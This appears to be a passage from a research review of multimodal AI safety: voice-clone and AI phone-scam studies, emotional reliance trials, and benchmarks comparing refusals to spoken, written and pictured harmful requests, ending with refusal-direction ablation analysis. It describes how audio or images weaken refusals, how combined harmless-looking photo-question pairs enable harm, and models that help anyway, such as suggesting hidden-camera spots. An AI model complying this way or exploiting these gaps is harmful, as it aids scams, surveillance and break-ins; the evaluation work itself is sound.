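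In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) played pairs of short clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices. Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

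Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger version of the identity test in *VIPBench*, with 1,290 listeners, 100 public figures and a newer cloning system. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59% of responses, compared with 69% for two separate real recordings of one person and 26% for two different people of the same gender and a similar age and accent.

These listeners also had more trouble with real voices, so the lower figure for clones doesn't mean that cloning got worse. On a scale where 0 is a comparable stranger and 100 is the real person, clones score about 77 in Tang and Groh's data, 100 × (59 − 26) / (69 − 26), and about 81 in the 2024 data. In both experiments, clones were much closer to the real person than to a stranger, but listeners didn't accept them quite as readily as the real voice.

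Neither experiment shows whether a mother could tell a clone of her son's voice from the real one. She knows his voice far better than most of Tang and Groh's listeners knew the celebrities' voices, which they failed to identify in 78% of judgments. But earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that people who know a voice are less likely to mistake recordings of one speaker for two different people. The same familiarity might lead her to excuse small flaws in a clone, especially if the voice sounds frightened.

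Many scams don't need a cloned voice, since a caller claiming to be from "the bank" can have any voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 scam openings, half in stock AI voices and half read by humans. Only 37.5% of the answers were right, worse than guessing. With so few listeners and only two human readers, this is poor evidence that AI generally sounds more human than people do. Hesitations written into the scripts may also have made the human readers sound artificial. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), a majority of the 47 listeners analysed correctly classified four of five authentic clips but none of the five fully synthetic ones.

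#### Do people do what the caller asks?

To succeed, a voice scam must persuade the listener to comply as well as fool them about the voice. For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might. The highest rate, 36.1%, was for a cloned voice playing a sister in distress, according to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the experiment. But a donation appeal in an ordinary human voice reached 32.6%, so a moving story may account for much of the effect. These figures count people who were unsure as complying, and people tend to misjudge what they would do in a real emergency.

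The listeners correctly identified AI callers 70% of the time but human callers only 24% to 46% of the time, so they seem to have suspected most callers of being AI. If half of all calls came from humans, their overall accuracy would be between 47% and 58%. The best predictor of their compliance that the researchers measured was how persuasive they found the caller, whether or not they thought the voice was human.

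An older experiment, *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), used live calls. Automated callers tried to obtain confidential details from 240 people, each playing a company secretary with access to fictional records. The callers succeeded with 124 of them, or 52%. Of the 60 people who received no warning about confidentiality, 46 gave the information away, and the number fell as the warnings became more explicit. Of the 116 who didn't disclose anything sensitive, 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to pass the request to a colleague. The rate at a real company could be lower, because the participants had nothing of their own to lose.

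The caller in that experiment was a cascaded system built around a text-only version of GPT-4. The developer of a text-only model therefore can't assume that nobody will use it to make phone calls. An audio-native model might hold a more natural conversation, but the basic ability to run a scam call existed before such models were common.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger is currently cheap automation rather than a new persuasive ability. They estimate that a scam operation paying human callers US wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI voice systems they studied would earn $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, recovering the cost of building the system would take 226 to 655 days of continuous calling. An operation paying lower wages would lose less. These results could change if AI calls became cheaper, even if the model became no more persuasive, so a fraud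 evaluation has to record cost as well as compliance.

#### What a voice classifier can stop

In internal tests, OpenAI's classifier for unapproved voices caught every meaningful deviation in GPT-4o's speech. Its precision in English was 0.96, so about 4% of its alarms were false. OpenAI doesn't say how many clips it tested. Even if the classifier missed none in 300 clips, its true miss rate could still be about 1%.

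The classifier addresses the only new part of phone fraud, which is imitating a particular person. It doesn't stop a model from running a scam in an approved voice, and it doesn't affect cloning software from other companies. OpenAI's red teamers found that GPT-Live complied by default with policy on voice cloning and impersonation. This result is about a safeguard, so it doesn't show how well the model could imitate someone.

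### Emotional reliance

Someone may come to depend on a model for comfort, see less of other people and find it hard to stop. GPT-Live's emotional reliance scores, discussed above, measure the model's responses, so they can't show what happens to a person over several weeks.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one. They also assigned personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

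OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports less loneliness, dependence and problematic use in the voice groups than in the text group, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. However, people who used the neutral voice for longer had less contact with others and more problematic use than text users. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), instead reports no significant effects of either mode or topic.

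There is good reason to distrust the adjusted result, because it compares only people who talked for equally long. If an engaging voice gets people to talk for ten minutes a day instead of five, and the extra minutes increase dependence, this comparison leaves out that harm and makes the voice look safer than it is. The heaviest tenth of users included more people from the engaging-voice group with no set topic than from any other group. This only hints that the voice increased use, but it is a reason to count time spent as an outcome of the trial.

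The text and voice groups also differed in more than sound. OpenAI gave each voice a different personality, and OpenAI's automatic classifiers found more emotional cues in the text model's messages than in those of either voice. The text model's warmth may therefore have hidden an effect of hearing a voice. People in the voice groups could also type, and nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, and the comparison would be biased if people who were becoming attached or bored dropped out of one group more than another.

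The trial could also have missed a modest effect. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison between two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations. A smaller difference could still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users, particularly if a few badly affected people accounted for it.

Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever group they were in. But lonely people may seek out a chatbot, so this doesn't prove that the extra use caused harm. At the start of the trial, participants with less social contact tended to use it slightly more.

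#### Reliance also develops in text

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed the same 981 people and found that daily conversations shifted their preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. They also ran two experiments in which people typed to either an AI or a human for five minutes about an emotional experience. Those who typed to the AI became more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had asked for a human, so the effect does not require a voice.

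In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to versions of the language model Llama on weekdays for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a personal relationship and others avoid one. People were 6 points sadder, out of 100, at the end of conversations with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. Attachment was strongest when the model was set to seek a relationship moderately. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

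On the first day, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth session, that lead had fallen to 4 points, but people had grown sadder about parting. A developer who tested a voice for one afternoon would see how much people liked it but would not detect the attachment that develops over later sessions.

Kirk and colleagues' method suggests a better way to compare voice with text, though they didn't make that comparison themselves. Researchers could give the same model the same degree of warmth in both modes and follow people for at least a month. Until someone does, evidence that text models can foster reliance is a reason for concern about voice models, but nobody knows how much voice adds to the effect.

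### Inference about people from a voice or photograph

Someone could record an anonymous caller and ask a model to identify them, or upload a stranger's holiday picture to find out where that person is staying. Employers or officials could use a model to guess applicants' nationality from their accents. A text model can make similar guesses from what a person writes, but it doesn't receive the person's voice or the background of the picture.

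OpenAI divides inferences from a voice into two kinds. Some have no good basis in the audio, such as the speaker's intelligence or religion, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to make these. Others are plausible, such as the speaker's accent, and GPT-4o may answer them with a hedge. Across both kinds, GPT-4o responded correctly 60% of the time in an early version and 84% at release. We can't tell from the combined score which errors made up the other 16%, and this matters because refusing to name an accent is much less harmful than guessing someone's religion.

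GPT-4o also has to refuse to identify people by their voices. It refused in 98% of the test cases where it should have, up from 83%. When a request was permissible, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, it complied 83% of the time, up from 70%.

These are safeguard scores too, so they don't show how often GPT-4o would have been right. To measure the ability, evaluators would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse and recordings of speakers whose identities they know. Specialised software gives some idea of what is possible. Tang and Groh tested several speaker-recognition models with equal error rates below 2%, meaning that at one setting they wrongly accept fewer than 2% of strangers and reject fewer than 2% of true matches.

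Voice recognition software with a 2% error rate is good enough to check a suspicion about one person but not to identify a stranger among thousands, because comparing a recording with 10,000 other people's voices would produce about 200 false matches. A general model could narrow these down using what the speaker says about their job or town, and a search tool would help further. The combination may be more dangerous than voice recognition alone, so a test should include recordings with such clues and let the model search.

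OpenAI's red teamers examined whether GPT-4o could identify people and places in photographs. In August 2024, OpenAI concluded that the model's text and image abilities posed no risks beyond those it had described for earlier GPT-4 models. That conclusion shouldn't reassure anyone about the far stronger models of late 2026.

A location test is fairly simple to build. Evaluators can take photographs that have never been online, remove the location data from the files, and measure how far the model's guesses are from the right places. They should then repeat the test with written descriptions of the same photographs. If the model places 40% of the photographs within a kilometre but only 5% of the descriptions, nearly all of the ability comes from vision, and a text test would have missed it.

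### Help with laboratory work from images

A photograph is most useful to someone who doesn't know what to describe. An expert can describe the features of a failed culture that matter, and a text model can work from that description, but a novice may leave out the most important feature. Many written troubleshooting questions contain an expert's description, so a good score on them can overstate how much a text model would help a novice. The score is also weak evidence of how much a model that can see the culture would help.

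The Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark of practical laboratory questions, comes closer because it combines text with images. A question can have several right answers, which makes guessing difficult. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices averaged 0.277 on this test with AI and 0.051 without it. Across all the benchmarks in the study, AI roughly quadrupled the odds of a correct answer. Novices scored lower with AI only on a long-form virology test, averaging 0.534 with it and 0.582 without it.

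OpenAI's card for GPT-Live reports no biology test with images. If a voice product accepts photographs, its developer needs results from tests with images for whichever model receives them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier, which measured completed work. For eight weeks, 77 participants had AI models and the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The AI group had received four hours of training in using the models. The models' safety classifiers were off, so refusals by those classifiers can't explain the result.

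Nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task. An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI probably multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, again with a wide margin of error.

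The trial provides less evidence about images. About 60% of the AI group uploaded pictures, and people who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. But people who were struggling may have uploaded more, which would hide any benefit. The researchers didn't assign anyone to a model without vision, so the trial can't separate the value of the pictures from that of the written advice.

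Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that novices gained a lot from watching someone do the work. A model that watches through a camera and talks a person through each movement might provide some of the help that written advice can't. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning novices to use the same model with text only, with text and photographs, or with live video and speech. Harmless tasks that demand the same manual skills would be enough, and the number of people who finish would be a better measure than how useful the advice sounds.

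## Does a model that refuses a written request also refuse it when it is spoken or shown?

A model that refuses a written request usually also refuses it when it is spoken or shown, as long as the harm is in the words and the model recognizes them correctly. In closely matched tests, models refuse an openly harmful request about as often when they hear it as when they read it. They do much worse when the words are harmless and only a child's voice or the contents of a photograph make the request dangerous. Refusal rates (the share of harmful requests that a model declines or redirects safely) are also harder to interpret when a model mishears, because it may give a harmless answer by accident. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary requests, without the tricks that attackers use.

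### When the harm is in the words

In 2024, OpenAI ran its safety tests on GPT-4o in both text and synthetic speech. The model avoided unsafe content 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech. It did not refuse harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech, so it hadn't kept its safety score by refusing everything. In a more detailed set of results in the same document, speech scored slightly higher than text on safety, at 100% against 99%. OpenAI concluded that its safety training on text carried over to audio. But the tests used clean readings of requests that OpenAI already trained its models to refuse in writing, which is probably the easiest case.

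*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader comparison. It has 22 tasks in English and Chinese, with 26,372 items on safety, fairness and privacy. In Tier 1, the words themselves are harmful, sensitive or stereotyped. Each item comes as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. In Tier 2, the words are harmless and only the sound signals a risk.

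The Tier 1 requests for openly harmful help cover 20 categories, from self-harm to cybercrime. The table shows how often five models refused them in English.

| Model | Text | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% |

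Only Gemini 3 Pro changed by more than three points, and it refused more often in speech. In Chinese, Gemini 3 Flash fell the most, from 89.1% in text to 84.7% in varied speech. Wang and colleagues discarded any synthetic clip in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong, so these requests were clearer than many real callers' speech would be.

Protection of secrets carried over to speech much less well. In one task, the user gives the model a password, account number or similar credential and asks it to repeat, format, check or save it. Gemini 3 Pro restated the secret in 24% of the written items and 78% of the clean spoken ones. Gemini 3 Flash identified 98% of the English spoken items as sensitive but still restated the secret in 89% of them, so a failure to recognise secrets doesn't seem to be the cause, at least in that model. People often read a number back over the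 phone to confirm that they heard it correctly, which may explain some of this behaviour. Even so, anyone nearby can hear the answer, and a developer who tested only in text would have missed the change.

#### A less reassuring result from real voices

In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) found that speech weakened safety in most of the open models they tested. Researchers from seven European institutions recorded requests in five languages, and the released data contain 26 real voices. About two-thirds of the requests concern dangerous or criminal acts, and the rest concern stereotypes. Up to 44% of a model's responses to spoken requests were unsafe or borderline. For one open model, Voxtral, attaching a recording with no speech in it raised the share of such answers by up to 20 percentage points over text alone.

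Differences between the two benchmarks could explain much of their disagreement. Savoldi and colleagues count borderline answers, which are especially common for stereotypes, while the refusal rates in the table concern openly harmful requests. Their speakers also read only the harmful statement aloud and typed a follow-up question, such as whether the statement might be true. The text version put everything in one written message, so the wording changed along with the medium. VoxSafeBench is therefore the better test of whether a model refuses the same request in both forms, though RedVox is better evidence about human voices. The RedVox results show that developers shouldn't assume an untested model will refuse spoken requests as it does written ones. The three proprietary models gave fully unsafe answers at most 3.1% of the time across all kinds of input.

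### When only the sound signals the risk

In test cases from Tier 2 of VoxSafeBench, a child asks how to use a power drill, someone with slurred speech asks for directions for driving home, and a user asks about a stigmatised diagnosis while other people talk nearby. An adult speaking clearly in a quiet room could reasonably expect an answer to each question. To respond safely, a model has to detect the child's voice, the slurring or the nearby conversation, and then warn the user, decline or redirect them.

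Most models did not change their response when the speaker sounded like a child. GPT-4o-Audio answered every request in a child's voice directly, while Qwen3-Omni responded safely to only 0.5% of them and Gemini 3 Pro to 39.5%. When the speech was slurred, Gemini 3 Pro responded safely to 76.1% of requests and GPT-4o-Audio to 2.7%. When bystanders were audible, Gemini 3 Pro protected the user's privacy in 94.3% of cases and GPT-4o-Audio in 8.3%. Gemini 3 Pro mostly did this by warning the user and then answering.

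*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) found that the speaker's apparent age also made little difference when the words themselves were harmful. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B received the same requests in five synthetic voices. Its unsafe-answer rate was between 68% and 72% for every voice, with no significant difference between children's voices and adults'.

VoxSafeBench gives a response credit only if it mentions the warning sign, so a low score doesn't mean that all the uncredited answers were dangerous. Kimi-Audio scored 1.3% on requests in an angry voice even though it directly answered only 17.5% of them, because most of its other answers were off-topic or generic. A cautious answer to the child that never mentioned age would also get no credit.

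#### Do the models fail to hear, or fail to act?

Wang and colleagues argue that the strongest models can usually detect an audible warning sign and identify the right response, but don't link the sign to the response. They call this the speech grounding gap. Four checks help distinguish it from other explanations for a model's failure.

To make sure the requests were not suspicious from their words alone, a text model and then a human reviewer read every transcript without the audio, and the researchers rewrote or dropped any that seemed to need a refusal or a caveat. They also tested whether the expected answers were reasonable by adding the missing fact in writing, such as "The speaker is a child", and giving the text to three strong language models. The safest of the three responded as expected 92.5% of the time in the child's-voice cases and 100% in the slurred-speech cases.

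Next, the researchers played the original recordings and asked a direct question, such as whether the voice belonged to a child or an adult. Qwen3-Omni recognised the child 90.0% of the time, although it had responded safely to only 0.5% of the same recordings. To check whether the synthetic speech was causing the failures, the researchers also had three adults record some of the scripts. Average scores changed by no more than 3.2 points. The adults' recordings covered anger, bystanders and two kinds of background sound, but not children's voices or slurred speech.

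Combining the results from the direct question and the written warning sign gives an estimate of how much of the failure comes from hearing. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro does worse in speech than in writing only because it sometimes misses the warning sign, and it never responds safely without noticing the sign. Its safe-response rate in speech should then equal the rate at which it identifies the sign when asked, multiplied by the rate at which it responds safely when the sign is written.

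| Warning sign | Identified when asked | Safe when written | Expected from sound | Actual from sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83.1% | 85.0% | 71% | 39.5% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 75.0% | 63% | 42.5% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 92.0% | 85% | 76.1% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 32.0% | 21% | 16.3% |
| Bystanders | 91.5% | 100% | 92% | 94.3% |

The first two rows support the diagnosis well. Mishearing explains only part of the loss, and another 20 to 30 points are lost even though the model apparently detects the child's voice. The gap is small for slurred speech and absent for bystanders. With anger, the model usually responds wrongly even when told in writing that the speaker is agitated, so the main problem is that it hasn't learned to calm the person down first. Wang and colleagues also treat anger as an exception.

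The direct question reuses recordings from the child-voice test, so a model inclined to answer "child" would score well without detecting any difference. MiMo-Audio's score of 1.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, suggests that it nearly always answered "adult". But Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3 Pro can detect something of a speaker's age. When asked to choose between a child, a middle-aged adult and an older one, they were right 59% and 76% of the time, respectively, compared with 33% for guessing.

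The researchers also reminded every model beforehand that the right answer might depend on who was speaking, how they sounded and what was in the background, and they chose obvious warning signs. Real callers don't give this reminder, and their warning signs are often less obvious, so these models would probably do worse in everyday use. Newer models may do better, but a text refusal score isn't evidence that they do, because a text test contains no voices or background sounds.

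### Why mishearing distorts refusal rates

A spoken request can fail to get harmful help because the model refused it or because the model didn't understand it. If a model that misunderstands a request never gives harmful help with it, then

harmful-answer rate = chance of understanding × chance of complying once understood.

The assumption is nearly true. In RedVox, only 0.34% of all outputs were unrelated to the request but still unsafe or borderline.

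Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 harmful requests in writing and then reads them aloud. The numbers are invented.

| Test | Requests understood | Complies once it understands | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Speech | 500 | 16% | 80 |
| Speech, after better hearing | 950 | 16% | 152 |

The model is more willing to help with a harmful request it understands when the request is spoken than when it is written. It still looks safer in speech, with 80 harmful answers instead of 100, because it understands fewer of the requests. If the developer improves its speech recognition, the number of harmful answers nearly doubles with no change to its safety training.

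A refusal rate can mislead when a model mishears a request and gives a confused but harmless answer. Counting every harmless answer as a refusal makes the model look safer than it is, while counting only explicit refusals makes it look more dangerous than it is, because the confused answers lower its refusal rate.

Savoldi and colleagues separate out answers that are "safe by accident", meaning harmless only because the model misunderstood the request. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest of their eight models overall, but 9.9% of its answers were of this kind. The problem also arises in writing. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an automated audit of 200 harmless answers that four small models gave in Chinese or Hindi. The audit classified only 40% as real refusals and 51.5% as evading the request over language or failing to produce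 a usable answer. In larger models, most of the harmless answers were real refusals, so separating out accidental safety is likely to matter most for weak models and difficult audio.

#### Correcting the rate

Evaluators can estimate how often a model understands requests by adding harmless ones with the same structure. *SpeechJBB* (2026) did this with speech that mixes two languages. Off-topic or confused answers to the harmless requests rose from 4.6% with one language to 16.7% with two. Harmful answers also rose, from 16.4% to 20.9%, although worse understanding should have reduced them. If the confused answers measure misunderstanding, the chance of complying with an understood request rose from about 17% (16.4 / 0.954) to 25% (20.9 / 0.833). That is an increase of about 8 percentage points, compared with 4.5 in the uncorrected figures.

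In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026), Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues instead checked whether each answer showed that the model understood the request. They tested two open models, Phi-4 and Qwen2-Audio, on 1,400 harmful requests spoken in a single synthetic voice. A judge model discarded answers that showed no understanding and sorted the rest into four classes: refusals, harmless answers without a refusal, risky answers with warnings, and plainly harmful answers. The researchers count the last two classes as unsafe.

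| Among understood requests | Phi-4 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Answered harmlessly | 39.6% | 41.9% |
| Answered unsafely | 9.9% | 11.4% |

When the refusal rate was 50%, most of the remaining answers were harmless. On controversial topics, Phi-4 refused only 10% of requests but gave unsafe answers to only 1%. Aloufi and colleagues compared speech with text and found that safety deteriorated in speech by 22% for Phi-4 and 31% for Qwen2-Audio. These are relative changes, so they don't mean that unsafe answers rose by 22 or 31 percentage points.

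Misunderstood requests had little effect on the spoken results. Based on the percentages in each category, the judge counted about 96% of Phi-4's answers and 91% of Qwen2-Audio's as showing understanding. Multiplying these shares by the unsafe rates gives harmful-answer rates of about 9.5% and 10.4% across all requests, only slightly below the corrected figures.

The judge had to infer understanding from the answer, though, and was instructed to accept any refusal that seemed related to the request. A model that said "I can't help with that" whenever the audio was unclear could therefore be marked as having understood. The safety labels are also uncertain, because a human annotator agreed with the judge on safety in only 68% of a sample of cases, compared with 96% on understanding. The 1.5-point difference between the models' unsafe rates is therefore weak evidence that one is safer than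 the other.

Looking only at understood requests can also skew the comparison, because the requests a model makes out in difficult speech may be shorter or blunter, and therefore easier to refuse, than those it misses. Comparing them with the full set of written requests would mix the effect of speech with differences in the requests themselves. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which studied written requests that combine languages, treats this kind of comparison as a secondary check for the same reason. To see whether the safeguards have changed, a developer can reduce the problem by comparing only requests that the model understood in both forms. The developer should still report the uncorrected rate, which measures how often the system gives harmful help now.

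### Understanding the words but missing the harm

A model can recognise every word of a spoken request and still fail to identify it as dangerous. Han and colleagues measured this with 2,902 short first-person videos, each paired with a harmful request of the kind someone wearing smart glasses might make. They checked whether a model refused, and also asked it what the user wanted to do, who might be harmed, how, and with what result. They counted a model as understanding the request if it identified the action and enough of the harm.

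This gives four outcomes. The model may recognise the harm and refuse (Ideal Guard), refuse without recognising the harm (Reflexive Refusal), recognise the harm but help anyway (Alignment Gap), or neither recognise the harm nor refuse (Comprehension Gap).

| Model | Ideal Guard | Reflexive Refusal | Alignment Gap | Comprehension Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 6.0% |
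| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0% | 15.6% | 17.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1% | 7.2% | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VITA-1.5 refused about equally often, 23% and 26% of the time, but Qwen usually understood the harm in the requests it refused, while VITA usually didn't. VITA's refusals may therefore be less dependable when the wording changes, although the experiment didn't test that. Gemini 3 Flash recognised the harm in 71% of requests and complied with half of those. In response to a request about secretly recording someone, it correctly explained the harm but still suggested places to hide the camera.

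A model that hears a request but overlooks the danger has no reason to refuse it, whereas a model that mishears the words rarely gives useful harmful help. Han and colleagues found that, across all the models, models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and only 24.4% of the others. The simple formula for mishearing therefore doesn't apply to these results.

VITA's Comprehension Gap may also be overstated. Han and colleagues counted every response as unsafe unless it refused or safely withheld help. VITA correctly identified what the user wanted in only 34% of cases, so some of the answers counted as unsafe could have been useless replies to a different question. A separate category for such answers, like the one in RedVox, would show how many there were.

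### When the request comes with a picture

With images, as with speech, whether a model refuses seems to depend mostly on the words of the request. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten vision-language models on the same harmful written requests with no image, a blank one, a harmless one or a harmful one. Five models refused more than 90% of the requests in all four conditions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was an exception, refusing 90.7% without an image but 76.9% with a harmful one. In about half the cases where it stopped refusing, it mentioned the image before complying.

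The models refused much less often when the image was harmful but the typed question was not. Nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. Answering isn't always a failure, because someone may have a good reason to ask what a disturbing picture shows. The models refused more often when the image contained harmful writing, but the rates ranged from about 10% to 60%.

A fair comparison between text and images needs a blank image as a control. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that attaching an image, even a blank one, can change whether a model refuses. If a developer compares a plain text request only with the same request and a real photograph, a difference could come from the photograph's content or from the presence of an attachment. Silent recordings can serve as the control in an audio test, as Voxtral's results show.

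#### A harmless question and a harmless picture

Suppose someone photographs the keypad beside a neighbour's front door and asks, "Which buttons look the most worn?" The question and the photo are each harmless alone, but together they could help the person break in. A text-only test therefore can't measure whether the model would refuse the combined request.

Some image safety tests don't cover harmful requests in which the text and the image each look harmless. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts benchmarks by whether the text and the image are each safe. In MM-SafetyBench, for example, the written instruction is usually harmless and the image carries the harmful intent, so a good score on it is weak evidence about pairs in which neither half looks harmful. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) includes such pairs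 as a separate category, so an average doesn't hide their results.

Building these image-question pairs takes care, because the question can easily reveal the danger without the image. In *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a checking model first reads the question alone and rejects it if the wording is already harmful. It then checks that the image shows the fact that creates the risk, and that a full answer to the pair would enable harm. Each image also gets a harmless question with a helpful answer. Otherwise, a model could do well by refusing everything about keypads. The researchers use these pairs for training, but the same checks would suit a test.

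*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) likewise pairs its harmful combinations with harmless counterparts. It reports that training models on simple harmful-or-harmless labels makes them much better at detecting familiar kinds of combined harm, but that this improvement transfers poorly to new kinds. A developer should therefore reserve some kinds of harm for testing.

The written-fact check from VoxSafeBench would work for pictures too. An evaluator could replace the photograph with a sentence saying it shows the keypad on a neighbour's front door, and ask the same question. If the model refuses the written version but answers the one with the photograph, it can refuse when the danger is stated in text, but it either missed the danger in the picture or failed to act on it. Asking the model what the photograph shows would help distinguish between these two failures.

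## Why does safety training on text carry over to sound and images in some models and not in others?

Most voice and vision models are built around a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful written requests. Those refusals carry over if the parts that process sound or images put the language model in roughly the same state as the written request would, and if training on sound or images has not weakened the refusals. Models differ in both respects. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested two audio models that share a language model. Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful spoken request, while Audio Flamingo 3 refused only 68%. Nearly all the evidence on causes comes from open models like these, because researchers need access to a model's internals to collect it.

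### How a refusal reaches a spoken or pictured request

A language model processes a request in layers, and after each layer it represents the request as a list of thousands of numbers, called its internal state. Safety training adjusts the model so that the states typical of harmful requests lead to answers that begin with something like "I'm sorry". Because most training examples are text, the model learns this response mainly for the states that text produces.

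Speech and photographs reach the language model through an encoder and an adapter. Developers of image models often train the adapter by rewarding accurate captions, which teaches it to convey what a picture shows but not to trigger refusals. The language model may therefore interpret a picture correctly while its safety training has little effect on its response.

Researchers study this with the refusal direction, the signal that Gupta and colleagues found to be weaker in most models when tools were present. They record the model's state at the end of many harmful and harmless requests and subtract one average from the other:

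refusal direction = mean state for harmful requests − mean state for harmless requests

They then scale the result to unit length. To score a new request, they take the dot product of its state and the direction. A higher score means the state lies further towards refusal.

In a simplified example, each of a model's states has only two numbers. Harmful requests average (6, 8) and harmless ones (0, 0), so the direction from harmless to harmful is (6, 8), or (0.6, 0.8) after dividing by its length of 10. Along this direction, harmful requests score 10 on average and harmless ones 0. The model refuses any request that scores above 5.

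| Request | State | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in writing | (5, 6) | 7.8 | Refuses |
| The same, with an image that adds (−4, −1) | (1, 5) | 4.6 | Answers |
| The same, with an image that adds (−4, 3) | (1, 9) | 7.8 | Refuses |
| Harmless, in writing | (1, 1) | 1.4 | Answers |
| The same, with an image that adds (3, 4) | (4, 5) | 6.4 | Refuses |

The first image lowers the refusal score by 3.2, enough that the model no longer refuses the request. The second moves the model's internal state further, but at right angles to the refusal direction, so the score stays the same. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore measures only the movement along the refusal direction, which it calls the safety-relevant shift. The last image moves the state towards refusal, far enough that the model declines a harmless request.

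A blunter request that scores 9.5 as text would still score 6.3 with the first image, and the model would refuse it. Shifts of this size should matter most for borderline requests. That would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that models refuse openly harmful requests about equally often in speech and in text.

*Compositional Unalignment* cites some studies that found several independent safety directions in real models, and others that found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A single score can therefore miss part of what makes a model refuse.

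### Do audio models reuse the refusals they learned in text?

Foo and Lee tested this by removing the refusal direction at different points in five audio models. They used 588 harmful requests, read aloud by a synthetic voice, and paired each with a harmless request on the same subject. They measured the effect using what they call the refusal margin, which is how much more likely a model is to open its answer with a word like "Sorry" than with one like "Sure".

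Removing the direction at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni's 28-layer language model lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, while removing the equivalent direction at the adapter lowered it by only 0.013. The researchers also calculated a direction from written requests alone. Removing it while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the direction calculated from speech. This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Omni refuses spoken requests largely with what it learned from text.

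The recordings were written requests read word for word, so the model may have been working from something like an internal transcript. With paraphrased recordings, the effect was still 75% as large. A bigger problem is that only the harmless requests came from templates. When Foo and Lee recalculated the direction using more natural harmless requests, removing it lowered the margin by 1.79 instead of 7.10. The direction probably captures some differences in phrasing as well as harm.

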